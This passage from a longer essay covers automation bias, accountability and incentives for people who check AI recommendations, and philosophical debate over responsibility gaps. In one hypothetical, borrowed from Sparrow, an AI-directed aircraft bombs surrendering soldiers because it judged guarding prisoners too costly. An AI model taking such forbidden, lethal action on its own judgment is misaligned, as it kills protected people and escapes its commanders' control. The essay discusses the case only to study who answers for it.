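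The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation of a tool used to screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of its errors. Skitka's students also did better with a flawed aid than without one, so poor checking alone does not show that an agency should reject a system. Public review could become a formality too, especially if few people can assess the agency's evidence. But Green's demand for evidence is reasonable even if one disagrees with the rest of his argument. An agency that claims its reviewers will catch errors can test this by inserting known errors into their work and counting how many they find.

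### Telling people that they will have to answer

Few researchers have tested whether accountability makes people check AI better. Wilkins (2019) reviewed the literature in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* and found only two published experiments on accountability in people's work with automation, both of which reported benefits.

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some students in a simulated cockpit accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors. In an earlier paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues also found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias.

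*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, where a mistake could mean firing on their own side. Some had an aid that was right 80% of the time, and others had one that was right only 60% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, but not among students who were accountable for their performance, so accountability seems to have protected them from a bad aid. However, each combination of reliability and accountability had only about thirteen students, so the result could easily change in a larger sample.

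Holding professional pilots accountable, however, had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. One explanation is that pilots already answer to their airline and to regulators, so answering to an experimenter adds little. Another is that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, so the feeling might not cause the checking. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. Either way, results from students may overstate how much accountability helps people who already have a professional duty to be careful.

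Simply telling people that they are responsible seems to do even less. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. They told one group that the system could make errors, told another that they were responsible for the decision, and gave a third only general information. Participants who were told about possible errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but those who were told they were responsible did not. Participants who checked more thoroughly tended to select more suitable applicants.

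These results fit Skitka's finding that students made fewer commission errors after she explained automation bias to them. Unlike a warning about errors, a reminder of responsibility doesn't help people know what to look for. It is also much weaker than accountability in Bovens's sense, because it does not create a forum that can question them.

Wilkins tested whether people behave differently when they expect to be questioned later but have no authority figure in the room, which is how most employees work. Forty participants played a simulation that involved sharing resources with an automated agent. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: the number of resources they shared, the player's score and the agent's score. They did not differ significantly on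 his measure of accountability, which was how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Because one group also believed that nobody was recording its play, he could not attribute the differences to the expected interview alone.

He also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. A student in a laboratory expects questions within the hour, but a loan officer might work for months without anyone asking about a file. By then, the prospect of being questioned may have little influence on him.

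### Who asks, and what they ask about

Accountability can also make people worry more about how they look without making them more careful. In a 1999 review, which Wilkins summarises, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know their audience. Wilkins notes that employees usually know their audience. An employee who knows that his manager championed the AI system can please her by agreeing with it.

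People may expect an algorithm's estimate to be easier to defend than their own opinion, even when they have no manager to please. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023), participants estimated the value of a house, then revised their estimate after seeing a second one from either an algorithm or an estate agent. Some were deciding whether to sell the house, while others were reporting its value on a loan application, where they could expect somebody to scrutinise the figure. When the researchers gave no information about the adviser's accuracy, participants reporting a value relied on the algorithm more than those deciding whether to sell.

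The researchers suggest that people under scrutiny want to appear objective and regard algorithms as less biased than people. In a follow-up experiment that supports this, participants whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than those whose goal was to be accurate. Information about the algorithm's imperfection weakened its appeal. Telling people that it had a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on it less among those reporting a value than among those deciding whether to sell. The experiment shows that scrutiny can make people rely more on an algorithm, but it measured how far they moved towards the advice, so it cannot show that the extra reliance made their estimates worse.

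It also matters whether people must answer for the outcome of a decision or for the process they used to reach it. An employee who answers for outcomes faces questions if a loan he approved is not repaid, while one who answers for the process must show which documents he read and why he agreed with the system. Luck affects outcomes, since a borrower with excellent prospects may lose her job a month later. Answering only for outcomes also encourages wrongful refusals, because the bank learns when an approved borrower defaults but rarely learns that a rejected applicant would have repaid.

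Lerner and Tetlock also favour an audience interested in how people reach their decisions. The flight experiment weakly supports this for automation, because the pilots who checked more felt accountable for how they used the automation as well as for their performance. But people who answer for a process can learn to look careful without being so. If the software logs which payslips an employee opens, for example, the employee may open them all without reading any.

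### Why a rational person accepts worse advice

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) show in *When Thinking Pays Off* that because checking takes effort, a rational person with perfect information could behave much like someone with automation bias, which can look like laziness or misplaced trust. In their model, a person sees the AI's recommendation and either accepts it or works out the answer independently. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and a person who works out the answer is right with probability P_H. A correct decision brings a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and working out the answer takes effort λ whether the decision is right or wrong.

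Accepting the advice is therefore worth, on average:

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI(γ + β) − β

Working out the answer is worth:

P_H(γ + β) − β − λ

The person accepts the advice if accepting is worth at least as much as working it out. The −β appears on both sides and cancels, and dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If checking took no effort, the person would accept the advice only when the AI was at least as accurate as they were. Effort lowers this threshold. Suppose the employee at the bank is right on 85% of the files he reads himself, the effort of reading a file is 0.2, and the reward and penalty are both 1. He will accept the system's recommendations if the system is right at least 75% of the time, since 0.85 − 0.2/2 = 0.75. If it is right 76% of the time, he will accept its recommendations and lose nine percentage points of accuracy to avoid reading the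 files.

A heavier penalty makes him more careful. If the penalty for a wrong decision is 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 80%, since 0.85 − 0.2/4 = 0.80. The bank could get the same effect by leaving the penalty at 1 and making the file clear enough to halve the effort of checking from 0.2 to 0.1. Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be especially serious in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make checking burdensome and pay may not reflect the value of independent judgment.

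The model assumes that the penalty for an error is the same however the person arrived at it, which is not true if managers question an employee mainly when he overrules the system. Holstein and colleagues do not consider this case, but their model is easy to extend to it. Suppose that the penalty for an error is 3 after the employee has overruled the system and 1 after he has followed it. With the other figures unchanged, working through the file is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.2. Accepting the recommendation is worth 2 × P_AI − 1, which reaches 0.2 when P_AI is 0.6. He will now follow a system that is right more than 60% of the time, although he would be right 85% of the time if he worked through the file himself.

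| Cost of an error after following the AI | Cost of an error after deciding independently | Accuracy from which he accepts the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 3 | 1 | 87.5% |

The extension overstates the effect somewhat, because it treats every error after an independent review as a case where he overruled the system, when sometimes both would have reached the same wrong answer. But it shows how a bank could punish errors more severely and get less checking. The last row shows that he will check too much if mistakes are punished more when he follows the system. He will work through files even when the system is right 87% of the time and he would do slightly worse. To encourage the right amount of checking, the bank would have to question him as closely when he agrees with the system as when he disagrees.

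The model also predicts that people will rely less on inaccurate advice when the stakes are higher for them, but *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found that they relied on it more. In the experiment, 52 online participants diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of virtual creatures made of blocks. They diagnosed each creature once without help and once with an AI recommendation, which was right for 28 of the 40 pictures. For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. The high-stakes group was told that the disease was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but would start to lose the money if their accuracy fell below 90%.

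The high-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI but were no more accurate, and they accepted more of its wrong diagnoses. People who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct diagnosis when the AI contradicted it, but only in the low-stakes group. Johnson suggests that participants found it hard to verify their own judgment and deferred to the AI under pressure. Holstein and colleagues' model assumes that people know P_H, but fear may have lowered these participants' estimate of it. The difference between the groups was modest, and the high-stakes group also had a stricter target, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fear. Still, it is a reason to doubt that heavier penalties will make people check better when they are unsure how to check.

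### Paying people for their own judgment

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who work out the answer themselves and get it right, instead of a heavier penalty. If the bonus equals λ/P_H, it offsets the effort exactly, and a rational person accepts the AI's advice only when the AI is at least as accurate as they are. For the employee in the example, the bonus would be 0.2/0.85, or about 0.24.

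In a test of this idea, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. People and the AI were about equally accurate on ten of the photographs, the AI was more accurate on another ten, and people were more accurate on the remaining ten.

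The experiment compared three payment schemes, each with the same maximum of £1.80. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3 pence for a correct answer and a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they had classified the photograph themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence for a correct answer, but their bonus was 6 pence for photographs on which the AI's confidence was low and nothing for the rest.

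| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Variable bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI answers accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people were better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of answers that people accepted without trying, but only the variable bonus improved accuracy. It raised accuracy by just one percentage point overall, but by more than seven points on photographs where people were better than the AI. The second gain matters more because a human check is most useful in those cases. However, participants with the variable bonus also reported a higher mental load than those with no bonus and completed fewer photographs.

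The fixed bonus failed partly because people collected it without doing the work. They chose to classify a photograph themselves, then submitted the answer the AI had already shown them. Answers like this made up 45% under the fixed bonus, 32% under the variable bonus and 17% with no bonus. Some participants may have honestly agreed with the AI, but others admitted they had done it for the money.

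How often people disagree with the system can be a misleading measure of oversight. Green found that official guidance in Europe and the UK treats decisions as effectively automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. A bank that followed this guidance by setting a quota of overrides would repeat the mistake of the fixed bonus. Its employees could meet the quota by overruling harmless recommendations, which would make their judgment look independent on record without improving the bank's decisions.

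The experiment rewarded people for good decisions but did not require them to explain any, so it is only indirect evidence about accountability. Like Johnson's experiment, it used an AI system that classifies images. Checking a long, fluent recommendation from a language model may take much more effort, and the theoretical model predicts that people accept worse advice when checking takes more effort.

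The variable bonus also depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. Holstein and colleagues warn that an AI system's stated confidence may not match its accuracy, and that an employer would have to check that it does before basing pay on it. A bank with reliable confidence figures might not need a bonus. It could send the employee only the doubtful files, which would give him several minutes for each instead of forty seconds.

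## Is anyone responsible for harm that nobody foresaw or controlled?

An employee who carefully checks every doubtful file can still confirm a refusal that is wrong for reasons nobody could have spotted. Suppose the bank's AI system updates itself every night from new repayment records. During long roadworks, several shops that share a wholesaler miss their payments, and the system starts to lower the score of anyone who buys from that wholesaler. Another of its customers, who runs a sound business far from the roadworks, applies for a loan. Her application is a close call, so the employee reasonably relies on the score and turns her down. The developer tested the system well, the bank audits its decisions regularly, and nobody at either company knew that the system had learned this pattern.

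It seems somebody should be responsible for the refusal. But blame normally requires control and knowledge, and everyone involved can say they lacked one or both. Philosophers disagree about whether cases like this are real responsibility gaps and, if they are, whether anything other than blame can fill them.

### The argument from learning machines

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which for him includes knowing the relevant facts. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something the manual does not cover, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns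 down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

The next premise is that neither the developer nor the operator has enough control over a learning machine. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct a mistake. The knowledge in a neural network lies in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its developers can only test how it behaves. If the system keeps learning after its release, its behaviour also depends on what it encounters in use, and the earlier tests may no longer apply. It learns partly by trial and error, which makes some mistakes unavoidable. The operator often can't make up for the developer's lack of control, because the machine has more information or acts too fast.

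Matthias adds that society cannot do without such machines, since simpler programs can't handle tasks like traffic control or automated medical diagnosis. He concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. It is meant for places, such as poor rural areas, that have no experienced pathologist. The developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but did much less to prevent false alarms, which can cause healthy patients great distress and expense. Matthias thinks the programmer does not deserve blame for a false alarm, because he did his best by shifting the errors towards the less dangerous kind. If a pathologist checked every diagnosis, someone would be responsible, but a clinic with a pathologist would not need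 the machine.

Matthias's example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The developers foresaw false alarms and chose to accept them, though they could not foresee which patients would receive one. Matthias says that a known error rate does not help assign responsibility, because statistics cannot guarantee that a particular decision will be right. But people make many choices knowing only the odds, and others still judge those choices. If the clinic told patients they had cancer without arranging a second test, the patients could fairly ask who had made that decision.

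Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician on Earth, and society shares the cost. So the lack of a culprit can't be the whole problem. Anyone who argues that AI creates a responsibility gap has to explain why harm from an AI system's decision differs from an accident like this.

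### A weapon that chooses its own targets

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. In his view, an army that kills without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Armies would also lose a reason to fight lawfully if courts could not identify anyone to prosecute for war crimes.

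Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI system, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system has identified them correctly, but perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI system does it.

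The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. And the more the system learns from its own experience, the less its choices reflect those of its programmers. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders do not determine what that weapon does.

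Putting the machine on trial would make sense only if a court could punish it. Sparrow argues that a machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that would move people to sympathy. But such a machine would be a moral person, so an army that sent it into battle instead of a soldier would still be risking someone's life.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be fully responsible. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Matthias thinks society has to live with learning machines and deal with the gap, whereas Sparrow thinks armies should not deploy weapons that create one.

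The comparison with child soldiers can also support the opposite view. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, describe an officer who arms a child who then kills civilians. They expect most people to hold the officer responsible, since he knowingly started something he could not control. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also disagrees with Sparrow and looks for responsible people within the military chain of command. Sparrow's case for excusing the officer depends on the weapon making choices in a stronger sense than being hard to predict, and he admits that this sense remains somewhat mysterious. He also says the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons.

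### What counts as a gap

Johannes Himmelreich, who rejects Sparrow's conclusion, has proposed conditions that are meant to pick out all and only the real gaps. As Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, reports them, a gap exists if and only if:

1. a "merely minimal agent" does something;
2. nobody is responsible for it; and
3. if a human being had done the same thing, that person would have been responsible for it.

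A merely minimal agent pursues goals but is not a moral agent. The first condition therefore excludes floods and landslides, which pursue no goals. The third condition helps to distinguish gaps from ordinary accidents. Sparrow's aircraft clearly meets it, because a pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal. The cancer system may not meet it, because even a careful pathologist can mistake a healthy cell for a cancerous one, and she would not deserve blame if the image was ambiguous. The refused shopkeeper's case is less clear. A loan officer who marked her down because of her wholesaler would have a poor reason, but his blame would depend on how strongly the repayment records seemed to support it.

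Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that can be assigned under leading theories and the amount that robust intuitions require. By this definition, a gap can exist even when some people are partly responsible. One of his examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual whose fault was serious enough for a fitting penalty.

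Lauwaert and Oimann do not count the ferry case as a gap. They argue that several people were responsible and that the difficulty was finding out who was responsible for what. The mismatch definition captures more of what troubles victims, but it relies on their intuitions being sound. Someone who loses a house in a storm may also want a culprit, but Da Silva agrees that there is none.

Some of these intuitions may reflect a wish to see someone suffer. John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for a harm but there is no suitable target. The shopkeeper might receive an explanation, an apology and compensation and still want someone punished. Danaher warned that this desire could lead people to look for a scapegoat, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*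 (2021).

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that even systems that do not learn can cause them.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | No individual could have predicted or prevented a crash involving an automated car |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
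| Public accountability | A public official who can explain a decision to a forum | A government relies on a private company's system, which the public cannot easily scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can act on it | Engineers and managers look only at the technical benefits of a system |

One of the four gaps concerns "moral accountability", which is close to answerability. The gaps have different causes and need different remedies. A system that explains its outputs might help the doctor, and a government could insist on access to the software in its contract, but neither would help with a harm that nobody could have foreseen. Da Silva therefore thinks that treating the four as one problem risks confusion.

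The longer list is still useful for testing excuses. If the bank's managers never asked what nightly updates might do to applicants, they failed in their active responsibility, and their ignorance may be their own fault. If it is, they are blameworthy and there is no gap in culpability.

### Blame for the decision to deploy

Some philosophers think that a lack of control is no excuse for people who chose to use a system they could not control. Lauwaert and Oimann compare them to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but knew the risk, weighed it up and decided to drive. They conclude that the driver is responsible, and so is a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or someone who uses a self-driving car. Neither can predict when or where an accident will happen, but both know, or should know,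 what kinds of accident are possible. Peter Königs goes further and, according to Da Silva, calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage" because harm from AI results from recklessness or malice by developers or users.

But knowingly taking a risk is not always wrong. Any driver could suddenly fall ill at the wheel, and people usually blame only those who had reason to think this was likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people in a remote district have biopsies and 100 of them have cancer. A local doctor without specialist training would miss 30 of the cancers. The cancer system would miss two but wrongly flag 60 healthy people, whom the clinic would send for a second test. The clinic foresaw these false alarms and may have been right to accept them. If so, a healthy patient who spends three weeks believing she has cancer has suffered a foreseen harm for which nobody deserves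 blame.

The argument therefore shows that someone chose the risk, but that person is blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable. Lauwaert and Oimann can partly accept this, because they use "responsible" to mean that someone is a proper candidate for punishment, whether or not punishment follows. Königs's claim is harder to defend, because the clinic was neither reckless nor malicious.

It is also unclear how precisely someone must foresee a harm. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a responsibility gap may remain when the consequences are unforeseeable. If foreseeing "a wrongful refusal" is enough, then every error by the loan system is foreseeable and gaps almost disappear, but gaps are very common if someone must foresee a penalty for one wholesaler's customers.

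Thompson's standard for executives is a middle course, requiring only that they knew mistakes of this kind were likely. By this standard, the bank's managers are responsible if they should have expected nightly updates to teach the system misleading patterns, as they should have if other lenders had already had this problem. As people learn how systems fail, fewer failures can be excused as unforeseeable. An officer who has read Sparrow's article, for example, can hardly call an attack on surrendering soldiers unimaginable.

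### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Others accept that nobody may deserve blame and look for a different kind of responsibility. According to Da Silva, Daniel Tigard argues that practices such as giving reasons can deal with some apparent gaps. The bank could explain to the shopkeeper how the system came to mark her down, though this would not get her the loan. Da Silva worries that if there are several kinds of responsibility, there may also be several kinds of gap, and closing one need not close another.

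*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) objects that the usual proposals don't explain why any particular person should owe the victim a response. Strict liability can make a company pay, and a professional code can oblige engineers to take responsibility, but neither shows that these are the right ones to respond. Goetze's answer is "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's begins.

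Goetze compares developers to the parents of a child who causes damage, because the parents' past actions helped to shape the child. Developers similarly choose the training data, set the goals and judge when the training has succeeded. These choices help to shape the system's behaviour, so developers owe victims a response even if they are not to blame.

Goetze treats entanglement as a matter of degree. It creates a duty when the connection is central to a person's identity, as parenthood often is, and only a weaker reason when it is not. This works better for families than for companies, because it suggests that an engineer who sees her job as a way to pay the rent owes victims less than a colleague whose job is central to her identity, even if they did the same work. Goetze's other argument avoids this problem because it depends on engineers' role, not on how they feel about it. Engineers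 are usually in the best position to anticipate and correct a system's faults.

### The lorry driver and the abundance of responsibility

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm from AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody could fairly blame the driver, but people would find him callous if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

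Kiener concludes that the driver is answerable. The child's parents can demand an account of what he did, and he owes them one. In general, Kiener proposes, a person is answerable for a harm if two clauses are true:

- The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- The person had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

The driver satisfies both, because everyone who drives has a duty to guard against collisions. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability" because, like strict liability, it does not require fault. The driver can avoid blame by showing that he was careful, but he still owes the parents an answer. He can answer simply by saying that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident.

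Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why a blameless person owes anything. Gardner held that someone who fails to do what a reason requires, even justifiably, then has a reason to do the next best thing, because the original reason does not "evaporate". A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, but didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. In the same way, the driver's reason to avoid harming the child remains after the accident. The next best thing he can do is to acknowledge his part, explain how it happened and assure the parents that he did not take their child's life lightly, and refusing to do so would add disrespect to the harm.

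The appeal to Gardner is the weaker part of this argument. Kiener assumes that the driver took all the care his duty required, so it is hard to see which reason he failed to act on. Kiener responds that what happened still differed from what the driver's precautions aimed at, but this stretches Gardner's idea.

The appeal to disrespect is more convincing. The driver owes the parents an account of his conduct, while a passer-by who only saw the accident does not, and the obvious difference is that the driver caused the death. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of such cases but says the argument is not conclusive.

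He then applies the two clauses to AI. Carol designs software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, who owns the car, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable.

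Any testers, interface designers, regulators and executives whose work contributed are also answerable. Having more people involved does not make each of them less answerable, although those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer. People whose work played no part are not answerable. For example, Carol would not be answerable for the crash if she had built only a backup system that would have failed but never came into operation.

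Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance" and admits that it creates a dilemma. Victims cannot question everyone who contributed, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He proposes that suitable people volunteer. By taking responsibility, they permit others to demand answers from them, so nobody has singled them out unfairly. This depends on people being willing to come forward. If none of them does, the shopkeeper gains little from being owed an answer by each of dozens of strangers, and she may not even know which companies were involved in her refusal.

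The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. On his view, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. An action reflects a person's judgment if they still endorse their reason for it despite the harm, or if it makes sense for them to look back at how they decided and change their way of deciding. The lorry driver had no reason to hit anyone and has nothing to change. Shoemaker could still think that the driver should speak to the parents, perhaps out of decency. If he is right about the driver, Carol and Dan are not answerable either, provided they were equally faultless.

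Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but there is no gap, because nobody expects anyone to be. So even if strict answerability is not genuine moral responsibility, it may remove the need for any other kind of responsibility. Once victims can demand and receive answers, he sees no further need for blame unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. He challenges those who believe in the gap to say what would still be missing.

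### What an answer leaves out

Sparrow thinks the relatives of the dead soldiers are entitled to know why they died. The engineers and the officer can explain why they built and deployed the aircraft, but they can't give reasons for bombing a surrendering column, because none of them decided to do it.

The shopkeeper is in a similar position. The bank can tell her why it uses the system and perhaps what caused the low score. It cannot give her anyone's reasons for judging her a bad risk on the basis of her wholesaler, because no person made that judgment. The lorry driver's case does not raise this difficulty, since his accident involved no decision to kill. Kiener's scheme therefore gives victims less in the cases that troubled Sparrow than in the lorry driver's case, from which it started.

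Nobody would be punished either, but that is a loss only if someone deserves punishment. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon describe a common reply to the gap, which is that such cases are accidents and the urge to punish is misguided. If nobody did anything wrong, any punishment would fall on an innocent person. Danaher has argued that leaving a gap is sometimes better than filling it.

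Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can escape blame will take less care. This concern is serious when the excuses are false or when people have arranged not to know, but weaker when the harm was unforeseeable, because the prospect of blame could not have led anyone to prevent it. Lauwaert and Oimann add that a programmer may be able to stop a system from repeating a mistake even if there is nobody to punish. They also argue that society can affirm a victim's worth in other ways, for example through a funeral. Strict answerability is at least meant to tell the family what happened and who was involved, which a funeral does not do.

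Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute. Some philosophers think that facts about a person, such as whether she had control, determine whether she is responsible, and that other people's reactions are at best a good guide to those facts. Peter Strawson argued instead, in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, that reactions such as resentment are part of what makes people responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who believed in the responsibility gap and also sided with Strawson.

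This helps to explain why the lorry driver persuades some readers and not others. If practices come first, people's expectation of an answer from him is a strong reason to think he owes one. But young children would not become responsible if most people began to blame them as they blame adults. Philosophers on Strawson's side therefore usually add that a reaction must be fitting. They must then say whether it is fitting to demand an answer from Carol, who did nothing wrong, and Shoemaker's objection applies again.

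### Could the AI system or the organisation be responsible?

All of these replies look for responsible individuals, but the AI system itself might also be a candidate for responsibility. Goetze discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that a system that learns from rewards and penalties might be sensitive to something like praise and blame. Goetze answers that retraining a system is more like retraining a dangerous dog than blaming a person. Unlike blame, a penalty in training does not treat its target as a member of the moral community who can recognise what was wrong.

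Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a responsible party must be able to feel the reactions of others, mentally or physically, and that AI systems currently cannot. They don't rule out that future systems could. They imagine a scientist gradually replacing all of a person's cells with microchips that do the same work, and ask whether it would still be nonsense to say that a robot might feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough for responsibility, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

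*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because of its history. People don't choose their upbringing either, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think that being engineered is worse for autonomy.

Legislators could make an AI system legally responsible without settling any of these questions, as they have done with companies. Matthias himself (2009), in *From coder to creator*, proposes five criteria for a purely legal form of responsibility for machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are wary of "electronic personhood", as lawyers call the proposal, because it may lead people to neglect the moral responsibility of humans.

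Another objection to electronic personhood is practical. As Da Silva notes, an AI system that cannot hold money cannot pay compensation. The law could require the developer to give it some, but if the developer gave it 50,000 euros, the system did 2 million euros of harm, and nobody else was liable, the victims would lose 1.95 million euros. Electronic personhood would then recreate the judgment-proof problem and protect the developer from most of the cost of the harm its product caused.

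Organisations are better candidates, because they can own property, explain their decisions and change how they work. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that holding them responsible is the only way to avoid gaps when a group does something that none of its members wanted. Da Silva recounts his example of a three-member committee at a firm that belongs to its employees. The committee must decide whether to cut pay to finance a safety measure. It will do so only if the answer to each of three questions is yes, and it settles each question by majority vote. The votes might look like this:

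| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Does this member support the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The committee imposes the cut |

The committee imposes the cut even though every member opposes it. A bank's committee could approve an AI system in the same way, with each member doubting a different part of the safety case. Each could later say truthfully that they had thought the system unsafe, but on Pettit's view the bank as a whole can be responsible for approving it. The members may still be at fault, because they knew how the procedure worked and any of them could have objected when it produced a result that all three thought was wrong.

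Christian List, who has written with Pettit on group agents, extends this reasoning to AI. According to Da Silva, List would fill gaps in AI responsibility the same way as gaps in corporate responsibility, by holding the system itself responsible if it meets the conditions. If it does not, he would require someone else to accept strict liability for the harm it does.

List's fallback is second best, because someone would pay for the harm without necessarily being responsible for it. The same doubt arises when a chief executive takes the blame for a company. Da Silva cites an earlier argument by Kiener that if the executive did nothing blameworthy, she cannot truly take on the blame, and if she did something blameworthy, there was no responsibility gap to fill.

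Matthias, too, has turned to companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". This differs from his 2004 complaint. A company that ignores the rules has control and knows what it is doing, so the difficulty is enforcing its responsibility.

Blaming an organisation for an unforeseen harm makes most sense when its members each knew part of what mattered. A branch manager at the bank may have known that the shops missed their payments because of the roadworks. An engineer may have noticed that the system had begun to give weight to suppliers. Neither knew enough to expect a wrongful refusal, but the bank could have expected it by putting the two facts together. If it had no procedure for doing so, the shopkeeper can reasonably blame the bank even though she cannot blame either employee.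 If nobody at the bank had any of these facts or any way to discover them, blaming the bank would be as unfair as blaming its employees. It could still owe the shopkeeper an explanation, a fresh decision and compensation.

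## When is it unfair to blame the person closest to the system?

Even if nobody at the bank deserves blame for turning down the shopkeeper, she will probably blame the employee whose name is on the letter. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in his position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, while the technology's reputation stays intact. Sometimes, though, the person closest to a system is at fault, and a fair judgment depends on what they knew and could have done.

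### How duty outlasts control

Blame starts to become unfair when designers give a machine control of a task but leave the formal duty with a person. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although the autopilot does most of the flying. Pilots who mainly watch instruments lose practice and pay less attention, yet they have to take over when the autopilot hands back control in conditions it cannot handle.

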